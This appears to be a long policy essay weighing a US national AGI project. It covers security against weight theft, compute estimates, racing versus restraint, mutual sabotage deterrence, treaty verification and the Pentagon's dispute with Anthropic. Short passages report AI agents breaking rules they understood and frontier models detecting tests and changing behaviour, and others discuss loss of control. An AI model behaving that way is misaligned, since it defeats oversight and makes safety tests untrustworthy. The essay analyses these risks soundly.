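Security strong enough to stop state spies would make an AI company feel like a weapons laboratory. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes data centres with no outside connections and military-style guards, rooms protected against eavesdropping, constant monitoring of staff, and a rule that several people must approve any code before it runs. An unnamed security expert told him that China could probably still steal a model's weights even if a private company did everything it could to protect them, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10%. One anonymous opinion is weak evidence for such an important claim, but Brundage, who wants international safety standards rather than a race, also thinks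 the leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state thieves.

Companies also have commercial reasons to stop short of full security. A developer that accepts a 10% slowdown for security falls behind rivals that do not. It also has to run its models for millions of customers, which is hard to do from a sealed building. A government could impose the same security requirements on every developer, so that none fell behind the others by complying.

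Government help may be necessary, but it is less clear that the government could do the job well. Aschenbrenner himself notes that hackers once stole 22 million security clearance files from it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from existing parts could bring Chinese spying or sabotage devices into its data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that model weights would need stronger protection than anyone has ever achieved.

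How much a theft would matter depends on when it happened. Chinese developers were only months behind in 2026, so a stolen copy of an ordinary frontier model would save them months. Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of the first model that can do AI research by itself, because China could immediately set thousands of copies to work on a better one.

### Buying AI and commanding it

A government can buy a technology without running the industry that makes it. The US military depends on steel, electricity and jet engines, but it leaves most of their production to private companies and keeps secret only the last steps that turn them into weapons. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the finished product is itself the weapon. If AGI is a general input like steel or electricity, the Pentagon could buy it like any other customer and guard its own data and plans.

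Aschenbrenner already concedes part of this in his comparison with Boeing. But unlike stolen electricity, stolen AGI might be used to build something more powerful, a superintelligence. The reply is therefore convincing for today's models but less so for a fully automated researcher. Even then, the government could require developers to reach RAND's fifth security level and send its own experts to help and inspect the results, while leaving developers to decide what to train.

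Aschenbrenner also argues that no country should let a chief executive control superintelligence, just as none would let one control a nuclear arsenal. American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the structures that AI companies set up to govern themselves collapsed at their first test. He also thinks regulators would be too slow if the situation changed every week. This is a good argument for public authority over the most powerful systems, but it does not show that the same officials should also be in charge of building them. A project that concentrated so much power would create dangers of its own.

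### How much faster a state could go

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025), Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimate how large a training run an American national project could manage. They start from what earlier government projects spent. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP and the Apollo programme 0.8%. The same shares of GDP in 2025 would be about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

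Their calculation uses the larger sum for three years, with 80% spent on hardware. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip buys about 22 billion operations a second, and they expect this to improve by 30% a year. They assume that the chips work at 40% of full capacity and that less precise arithmetic doubles their speed. The project could then perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations in a 100-day training run.

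A second method starts from Nvidia's sales. If the project gathered most of the AI chips that American buyers were on course to own, it would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in the same time. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, compared with the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think a determined government could secure this much power. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants in 2027, and the government has legal powers to give the project priority.

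Berg and Ho estimate that a national project would reach this scale, 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about two years early. Half of the gain would come from merging the main projects, which would multiply the computing power of the largest one by four or five. That power had been growing about fourfold a year, so the merger would be worth roughly a year of growth. Berg and Ho warn that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, that large purchases would raise prices, and that engineers need time for test runs however much money they have. Their estimate is about computing power, and nobody knows whether that many operations would be enough for AGI.

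Companies have since outspent the imagined project. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...* (2026). That is three times the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year, or about 2.4% of the GDP that Berg and Ho used. The comparison is loose, because the companies' total includes ordinary cloud services and buildings in other countries. Still, a government project of that size would add only about a third to the four companies' spending. If chip factories could not fill the extra orders, the government would mostly be outbidding the companies for the same chips.

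In 2026, then, a state could add more by pooling existing chips than by spending, but it could pool enough only by taking many of them from paying customers. The two-year figure is probably too high now, because a project that started at the end of 2026 would have one year of purchases behind it by the end of 2027, not three. The government would also have to choose between the fastest possible project and the most secure one, because, according to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, protecting the project against state attackers would slow research a lot, including research on safety.

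### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a long lead would allow a country to be careful, not that officials are naturally more careful than companies. A country two years ahead could stop for six months just as AI began to improve itself, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, but a country only two months ahead would not dare. Rival companies could use a lead in this way only if they all agreed, whereas a single project could decide on its own.

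The president, advised by the head of the project, would presumably decide whether to delay development for safety, and Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm key officials. He imagines a case in which safety tests give unclear results and a three-month delay would help, but then a report arrives that China has stolen the weights. The officials making the choice would be the same people who had justified the project by the danger of coming second, and they would be relying on secret intelligence that few outsiders could question. Aschenbrenner admits that he isn't confident a government project would cope.

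A rule made in advance, such as a law halting training whenever a model failed certain tests, would help, but Aschenbrenner does not propose one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists two relevant problems as open research questions: how to measure the American lead, and how a project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous.

The lead has to cover the pause, any error in estimating the rival's progress, and a reserve at the end. If the pause takes six months, the intelligence agencies could be wrong by another six, and the country wants to finish at least three months ahead, it needs a lead of 15 months. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive, so by his reasoning the reserve cannot be zero. A two-year lead would be enough in this example, but the American lead in 2026 was a matter of months.

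The six-month figure is a guess. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants an international halt. They think it could take decades to understand advanced AI well enough to proceed safely. If they are right, no realistic lead would be long enough.

How the country gets its lead also matters. Better security slows a rival down without bringing superintelligence closer, so all the time gained is available for safety work. But a programme that speeds up its own research by two years and then pauses for six months still reaches superintelligence 18 months earlier than it would have. Aschenbrenner could reply that the most useful alignment research requires advanced AI, both to study and to do the work, so the years before such AI exists are less useful. That may be true, but it means relying on systems that nobody has yet shown to be trustworthy.

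Barnett and Scher compare a US national project with private development under light regulation. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases. They expect less misuse by terrorists and criminals under a national project, because fewer people would have access to the models. But they also expect a greater danger of war and of permanent authoritarian rule. These ratings are their own judgements, and they oppose both options.

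### Whether speed could make the world more stable

Kreps argues that developing AGI faster could reduce the risk of war, whoever builds it first. In her view, the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how advanced their rivals are and assume the worst. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty about each other led to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. A shorter period would leave less time for such mistakes.

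She also thinks AGI would help governments understand each other. It could predict how a rival would interpret a blockade, or whether sanctions would set off a wider conflict. Countries could build their own systems but test them on shared assumptions, and even partial agreement between the forecasts would give diplomats a starting point for talks.

Kreps's argument depends on the assumption that governments can see roughly how well their rivals' models perform and how much computing power they use. She admits that a state might gain by hiding its progress while others disclosed theirs. The sealed project that Aschenbrenner wants would conceal much of this information. Her argument therefore supports rapid development in the open, not a secret national programme.

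Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because developers in a hurry cut corners on safety. Fearon's chapter suggests another doubt, that it would be very hard to tell good forecasts from misleading ones, because there are no past crises between states with AGI to test them against. Two governments might agree on a forecast that was wrong. Uncertainty would also continue after AGI arrived, since each side would still have to guess how quickly the other's system was improving.

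### What the winner would do next

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems. He models this on the agreements under which countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for help with nuclear energy. He wants allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to join the project itself, partly so that they could check how the United States used its power.

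The United States could impose these terms only if it had a decisive advantage, but that advantage would also let it break its promise later, so China could not rely on it. American restraint during the brief nuclear monopoly after 1945 gives China some reason for trust, but perhaps not enough to risk its independence. If Fearon is right about deterrence, China's nuclear weapons would keep it safe even if it refused the deal, and the two countries would have to bargain much as they do now. China might also act before the United States made the offer if it expected to lose the race.

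The project would also have to end domestically at some point. Aschenbrenner expects private companies to take over civilian uses once the initial danger has passed, while the government keeps the military ones. He proposes no date or test for declaring the danger over, and the officials best placed to judge would be those running the project.

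## The case that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Aschenbrenner argues for racing because he assumes that superintelligence would let its owner overpower every rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant that assumption and argue that it is a reason not to race. A technology that could defeat any army would frighten rivals into attacking before it was finished. It would cause a catastrophe if it escaped control, and it would give the few people in charge of it power over their own country too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that anyone who believes superintelligence is near and would be decisive should want an agreement instead of a race, but they do not try to show that either belief is true.

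They also adopt the racers' assumption that governments understand what superintelligence could do, act rationally, and care above all about their own survival. This is a version of what international relations scholars call defensive realism. It fits the reasoning of people who want to race out of fear of China better than that of people who want to race for supremacy.

### Why a rival might attack first

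Suppose the Chinese government learns that an American project is a year away from a superintelligence that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons. If the advantage is decisive, nothing China does after that year will help. A preventive attack would be very dangerous, but it might look less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman expect an attacker to choose a limited attack, such as a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, and to hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. War games are weak evidence about real governments, because the players risk nothing.

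Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a country to race without this danger:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and there would be less reason to hurry.
- The project might stay secret. This would be hard, because rivals can watch power use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
- The rival might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be close, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

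The third case is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal. He wants the United States to have a lead of a year or two so that it can use part of that time to work on safety, but China would have the most reason to attack when the United States had such a lead.

Protecting the project from spies creates a similar problem. China can keep up peacefully as long as it can steal the research, so blocking theft makes force more attractive. Moving the work to a few guarded sites also makes an attack easier, because there are fewer targets to hit.

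All this describes what a well-informed and rational government might do, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that real governments would go so far. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to destroy the rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and cite, among other work, a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on preventive attack. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself. A race could also raise the risk of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status the United States and China already dispute.

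Racing requires much less conviction than war, which weakens a reply Katzke and Futerman could make, that a government too sceptical to attack would also be too sceptical to race. A government that saw a 20% chance of a decisive advantage would have good reason to spend heavily on AI, but would be unlikely to risk nuclear war. A race could therefore go on for years without an attack. The danger of an attack would come later, if news from the laboratories raised the government's estimate from 20% to near certainty within a few months.

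### Losing control of a decisive technology

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of humans losing control of superintelligence is greater if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, though they take no position on how likely that loss is. An AI system that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. To be decisive, it would also have to be far ahead of every other country's AI, which probably means that it improved very quickly, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Quick progress is the hardest kind to make safe, because methods that worked on one system may fail on a far more capable one, and there would be little time to find new ones.

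The point about severity follows from the assumption. The point about likelihood is weaker, because quick progress may still leave enough time for safety work if alignment turns out to be easy, even though it leaves less.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains how speed could undermine safety work. It uses a simple model by Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI risk, in which development is safe as long as a developer's most capable AI stays below the level of capability that the developer could handle safely. Tests can warn a developer that it is about to cross that level, but they are useful only if it is willing to stop. Much current safety research consists of such tests, for example for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. A race makes developers less willing to stop, so it reduces the value of this research.

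They also respond to the claim that faster progress speeds up safety research because safety researchers need more advanced models. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers get better models sooner but have only half as long to learn from each before a more dangerous one arrives.

The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that competing developers are sometimes still willing to stop. But these pauses came after something had gone wrong, and a developer would not have the same chance to react if a model permanently escaped human control.

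### What a state would gain by winning

The dangers described so far make racing harmful to the states involved, but such a race can still be a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman are right that it is a trust dilemma only if each state prefers mutual restraint to winning.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that states care above all about survival. If survival is all a government wants, a reliable agreement gives it everything that victory could. Trying to win also carries some risk of war, loss of control or dictatorship at home, and even a 1% risk would be reason enough to prefer the agreement.

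But governments also want other things. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has announced that it intends to pursue "global AI dominance". Even a government without such ambitions might want superintelligence to cure diseases or make its citizens rich. If it valued these benefits enough to accept a 5% risk of disaster, it could be in a prisoner's dilemma after all. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore strong against people who want to race only because they fear China, but much weaker against people who would want to win even if China were no threat.

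A state that fears losing control of superintelligence could still choose to race. In one numerical example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers that outcome as bad as losing control. The United States builds it because 10% is less than 20%.

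Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, holding back would be safer. If racing added an independent 15% chance of a disastrous war, its total risk would be 23.5%, and holding back would again be safer. The choice depends at least as much on how China would respond to American restraint as on how dangerous the technology is.

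### Dangers that alignment would not remove

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that solving the alignment problem first, a common reply to worries about speed, would remove only one of five possible routes to catastrophe. An AI system that obeyed its operators perfectly could still help a dictator take over the world. Fear of such a system could still start a preventive war. Rapid change could disrupt one institution after another until society broke down. People could also gradually hand over so many decisions to obedient AI systems that nobody was really in charge.

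In an invented example where each of the five has an independent 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 23%. Solving alignment lowers it only to about 19%. The risks are probably not independent, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that evidence against one could make another more likely, since AI that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to a dictator.

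A broader argument against a race is that laws and treaties take time, and better AI can speed them up only a little. A parliament needs to debate a law, and hostile governments need to negotiate before they trust each other. The secrecy of a race would make both debate and negotiation harder.

The simplest of Rendall and colleagues' three dangers is that a country might start a race and lose it. If the United States drew China into a race and China won, the United States would have helped create the outcome it most feared. This is a good argument against starting a race, but it would not persuade someone who thought China was already trying as hard as it could.

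### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a technology executive, suggested that the threat of attack could prevent a race. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let the other dominate the world. An attacker could start with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and then bomb data centres. If that failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Neither country would try to build superintelligence, because each would expect the other to sabotage the project before it was finished.

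The name MAIM is a play on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. But in nuclear deterrence, states threaten terrible punishment after an attack, while under MAIM they mainly threaten to make a rival's project fail.

For MAIM to work, each country must be able to see what the other is doing, and both must know what would trigger sabotage. The sabotage must do enough damage to make the project not worth starting, without leading to a wider war. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that MAIM would probably fail on most of these points. The institute notes that he speaks for himself.

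Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help. He thinks this stage would last for months and that rivals would notice it. Abecassis thinks that is too late, because the last step to superintelligence might be quick. Developers will also approach the line gradually, as AI does a little more of the research each year, so a rival may never be able to say clearly that they have crossed it.

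Monitoring a rival is just as hard. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a model can gain new abilities after its main training ends. A foreign spy would know even less. Supporters of MAIM suggest that a country could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis replies that this is circular, because a threat to attack anyone who crosses the line isn't believable until inspections can show who has crossed it.

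Sabotage might also do too little. If a hacker corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the simulation exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. He admits this is a small sample. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not stop it.

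A country that expected to dominate the world might well accept a delay. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten worse punishment, such as attacks on targets outside the AI industry, which would raise the risk of war. The risk would rise further if AI companies became good at keeping hackers out, because missiles might then be the only threat left. A government might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed a superintelligence was being trained there.

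Peter Wildeford, who wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Oscar Delaney are also sceptical. AI Frontiers' reply to the critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, says that they and Abecassis doubt governments have enough foresight to act against a rival in time. It answers that security officials will understand the stakes, and that even a country's allies would be alarmed if that country let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

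Beijing's reaction to Anthropic's Mythos model supports both sides a little. It shows that governments can become alarmed quickly, but Beijing's known response was to support Chinese developers rather than attack American ones. Sabotage may have happened without outsiders knowing.

MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what states might do than as a policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are undecided about MAIM, think the threat of sabotage might still help by buying time for an agreement, but could also create enough hostility to make one impossible. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. A rival could see these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. But countries would have to give up much of the ordinary benefit of advanced AI, and few governments would accept that unless they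 were already very worried.

### If only one side holds back

Supporters of racing reply that if the United States holds back and China does not, China will take the lead. In Katzke and Futerman's model, too, a country is worst off if it holds back alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They argue for avoiding a race through agreement, and perhaps deterrence, not for the United States to stop unilaterally.

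They deny that a rival's decision is ever certain. China is more likely to race if the United States does, and the public evidence does not show that the Chinese government has decided to race. Supporters of the reply therefore have not established their assumption that China is certain to race.

Still, Chinese companies would not have to stop just because American ones did. Those that rely on copying American models would probably slow down as they caught up, but a year-long pause could easily erase a lead of months.

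How much it matters who is ahead depends on whether a small lead is decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a long series of levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. If so, being slightly ahead or behind matters little. Supporters of racing who warn that a short pause would be fatal must therefore believe that a lead of months is enough to dominate the world. Aschenbrenner does believe this, but if he is right, the leading country also has only months to make its own system safe.

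Countries could take some useful steps while giving up little or none of their lead. Rendall and colleagues suggest that they share what they learn about alignment even without a treaty, because nobody benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The comparison is imperfect because some alignment methods also make an AI model more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Sharing methods for detecting deception would therefore be safer than sharing methods for making models follow complicated orders.

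### What inspectors could check

Racers also argue that an agreement would fail because nobody could check whether the other side was keeping it. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would be true of an agreement covering all AI. They cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections have to prove that a country is complying without revealing its military secrets. Inspections are easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and the technology is not already in use throughout the economy and the armed forces, but AI in general meets neither condition.

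They think a superintelligence project would pass these tests, because it would need the largest data centres and because no economy can depend on a system that does not exist yet. Foreign governments can already watch for such a project from outside by using satellites to spot large data centres under construction and by tracking power use and chip purchases. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into the chips themselves. No single method would be reliable, but anyone cheating would have to evade all of them.

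Katzke and Futerman's case has become weaker since they made it in December 2024. Technology companies now build enormous data centres for ordinary business, so a large building full of chips is no longer a clear sign of a superintelligence project. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need access to the building or to information from the chips. That access could expose secrets, because someone who can examine a model closely may be able to learn how to copy it. Countries could help by keeping their military AI in separate buildings, as Katzke and Futerman suggest.

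An agreement that limited only large training runs would also miss some progress, because a developer can make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or training it further on a particular kind of task.

Better algorithms would make inspections harder every year. A treaty might ban training runs as large as the 7.4-gigawatt one Berg and Ho imagined for an American national project. But if algorithms continued to triple every year what a unit of computing power can do, as in Aschenbrenner's trend, a developer could get the same result with about 270 megawatts after three years and about 30 megawatts after five. Better chips would reduce the figure further. A 30-megawatt project would be much easier to hide among ordinary data centres.

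The treaty could lower its limit each year, but the limit would eventually cover computers that many companies and universities own. Rendall and colleagues think better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. A ban on large training runs might slow this down, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms. Even so, monitoring data centres would probably delay superintelligence by years but not prevent it permanently. The delay would be valuable if people used it to solve alignment or agree on something better.

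An inspection system must catch serious violations soon enough for other countries to respond, but it does not need to catch every violation. If a secret project needed a year to succeed and inspectors found it after three months, other countries would have nine months to act. If fully automated AI research cut that year to two months, inspectors who still took three months would find the project only after it had succeeded.

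Katzke and Futerman think countries would need little enforcement, since no rational state would want to cheat if it trusted the others. This is true only if they are right that the race is a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious and think enforcement would have to be very strong. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit that there are few concrete proposals. Sanctions might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world within a year.

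### The disputed chance of losing control

Many of those racing think the danger of losing control is small. In the 2023 expert survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. This was not an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, because an AI system could seek power and fail to get it. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

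There is now more evidence that advanced AI may be hard to control. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents broke rules they seem to have understood. Rendall and colleagues also note that the most advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, so a good test result is less reassuring than it used to be. Supporters of racing can fairly answthat nobody has shown that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, but nobody has shown that it would be controllable either, and the evidence does not support a precise probability.

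Katzke and Futerman's example shows when the size of the risk of losing control matters. If the United States can rely on China to hold back, even a small risk may be enough to make restraint the better choice. If it cannot, it has to compare that risk with the chance that China will build superintelligence first. Someone who puts the risk of losing control at 1% and the chance of China winning at 20% will want to race, while someone who puts the risk of losing control at 50% will not.

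The comparison also depends on how bad each outcome would be. In the example, Chinese dominance and losing control are equally bad, but losing control could mean human extinction. If extinction is ten times worse than Chinese dominance, a 10% chance of extinction is as bad as certain Chinese dominance. However, American restraint would not remove the risk of extinction, because a Chinese project could also lose control.

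If superintelligence could cure common diseases, delaying it by five years would lead to many preventable deaths. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the benefits of AGI are a reason to want it sooner. But a delay would only postpone most of these benefits, whereas extinction would end them permanently. Countries could also keep using less powerful AI in medicine while they worked on making superintelligence safe.

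### What each side has to believe

Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing rests on three assumptions. The first is that mutual restraint is better than victory, either because governments mainly want to survive or because the dangers of racing outweigh everything else they might gain. The other two are that the rival might hold back and that inspectors could catch serious cheating in time. Someone who thinks building superintelligence would almost certainly end in extinction can reject racing without the last two, because winning would be no better than losing.

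To support a race over restraint, one has to believe that superintelligence would be decisive and that the rival would build it anyway, openly or by cheating. One also has to believe that one's own country could win before the rival attacked the project or stole its results, and could probably control what it built. These beliefs are hard to combine, because a more decisive technology gives the rival more reason to attack, and the faster progress needed for a decisive lead leaves less time to make the AI safe.

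People who doubt that superintelligence would be decisive do not need to accept either list. They have less reason to race, but also less reason to fear a preventive attack or accept strict limits on AI. For them, the main questions are the usual ones about economic competition, military strength and product safety.

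## One project, several, or a joint international one

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI usually want both state involvement in building AGI and a single project instead of several. These choices are separate, since the US government could fund and supervise four competing laboratories, and one company could buy up or outlast its rivals without state help. State involvement mainly affects who can give a developer orders, while centralisation mainly affects whether anyone outside the project could refuse, expose or match what it does.

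### From contracts to public ownership

The lightest forms of state involvement are contracts and voluntary testing, which need no new law. An agency can buy AI under ordinary procurement rules with money from Congress, and a company can invite government experts to test its models. The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismisses this as no regulation at all, because no American authority can license frontier AI or halt it before it becomes too dangerous.

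The government can write compulsory security rules into its own contracts, but it has no general power to impose them on a developer that sells it nothing. President Biden took a step toward such rules in 2023, when he used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies disclose their plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of safety tests (Hastings-Woodhouse, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Congress could still pass a security law for every developer without changing the number of projects.

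A government can also become a part-owner. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for two kinds of share. Non-voting shares held by the public would spread the profits without giving officials any control. "Golden shares" would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety, but would not spread the profits. A company could agree to issue either kind. If it refused, the government would need a new law or something the company wanted in return. The idea has critics in different camps. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for accepting federal stakes in private companies. Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, argues that every major technological revolution leads to calls for central political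 control.

The Defense Production Act may give the president more power than any shareholder has. He can require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence, and he can control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that he might use this power to give one project so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. That would centralise AGI development without nationalising any company. She adds that people dispute whether the Act allows this in practice, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

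Competition law normally prevents monopolies, so Congress would probably have to grant an exemption for an open merger of the laboratories. Full public ownership would need an act of Congress too. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised it. The Constitution also requires the government to pay owners fairly for property it takes. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion in October 2026, according to a New York Times figure cited in the Common Dreams article. That is about eight years of the Apollo-sized budget that Berg and Ho imagined for an entire national project. Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction. Even if that is right, safety laws would be a much cheaper way to limit what the owners can do.

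### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government threatened to use some of these powers against Anthropic, a frontier developer. Anthropic had supplied its model Claude to the Pentagon, including for classified work, but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechInformed's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk after safeguards dispute*, the Pentagon said it would deal only with companies that accepted "any lawful use".

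On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to agree. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, and to invoke the Defense Production Act to use its software anyway. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too unreliable for the military to use and the second that the military could not do without it.

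Amodei did not give way. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with the company. Hegseth allowed six months for another provider to take over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). The government chose to shut Anthropic out rather than take control of its model.

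The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

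The two judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivering it. The court still thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

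Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

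The Pentagon has a serious argument that a restricted model might stop working during an operation, and that an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how an army fights. Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates basic rights. It also argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

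Whoever is right, the government put severe pressure on a developer without owning any of it. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The government used this pressure to seek the removal of limits on a model rather than the addition of them. People who want the state to run AGI development for the sake of safety therefore need a reason to think officials would keep restrictions that hindered the military.

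### What merging the projects would change

Forethought, a research non-profit, compares one Western project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough research note. It concludes that a merger would probably reduce racing between Western developers and would concentrate power, though by how much is unclear. It can't say whether a merger would increase or reduce racing with China, or whether it would strengthen or weaken protection against theft.

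A single Western project would face no Western competitor, and in formal models fewer teams often, though not always, means less risk. Forethought gives several reasons why the safety gain might be small. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain companies even if they stayed separate. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in rivals' models, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

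The regulation in this comparison does not yet exist, and financial pressure makes it harder for companies to slow down. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and cannot cancel about 80% of that, according to the Common Dreams article. A state project would not have to explain a pause to shareholders. Without effective regulation, a merger would therefore reduce racing among Western developers by more than Forethought's best guess.

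How a single American project would affect the race with China depends on China's response. Pooling American chips could give the United States a larger lead, and so more time to slow down later. But China might merge its own laboratories, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. If pooling saved the United States 12 months and merging saved China 9, the American lead would grow by only 3 months. If merging saved China 15 months, the lead would shrink by 3. A central project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and might provoke China into blockading Taiwan.

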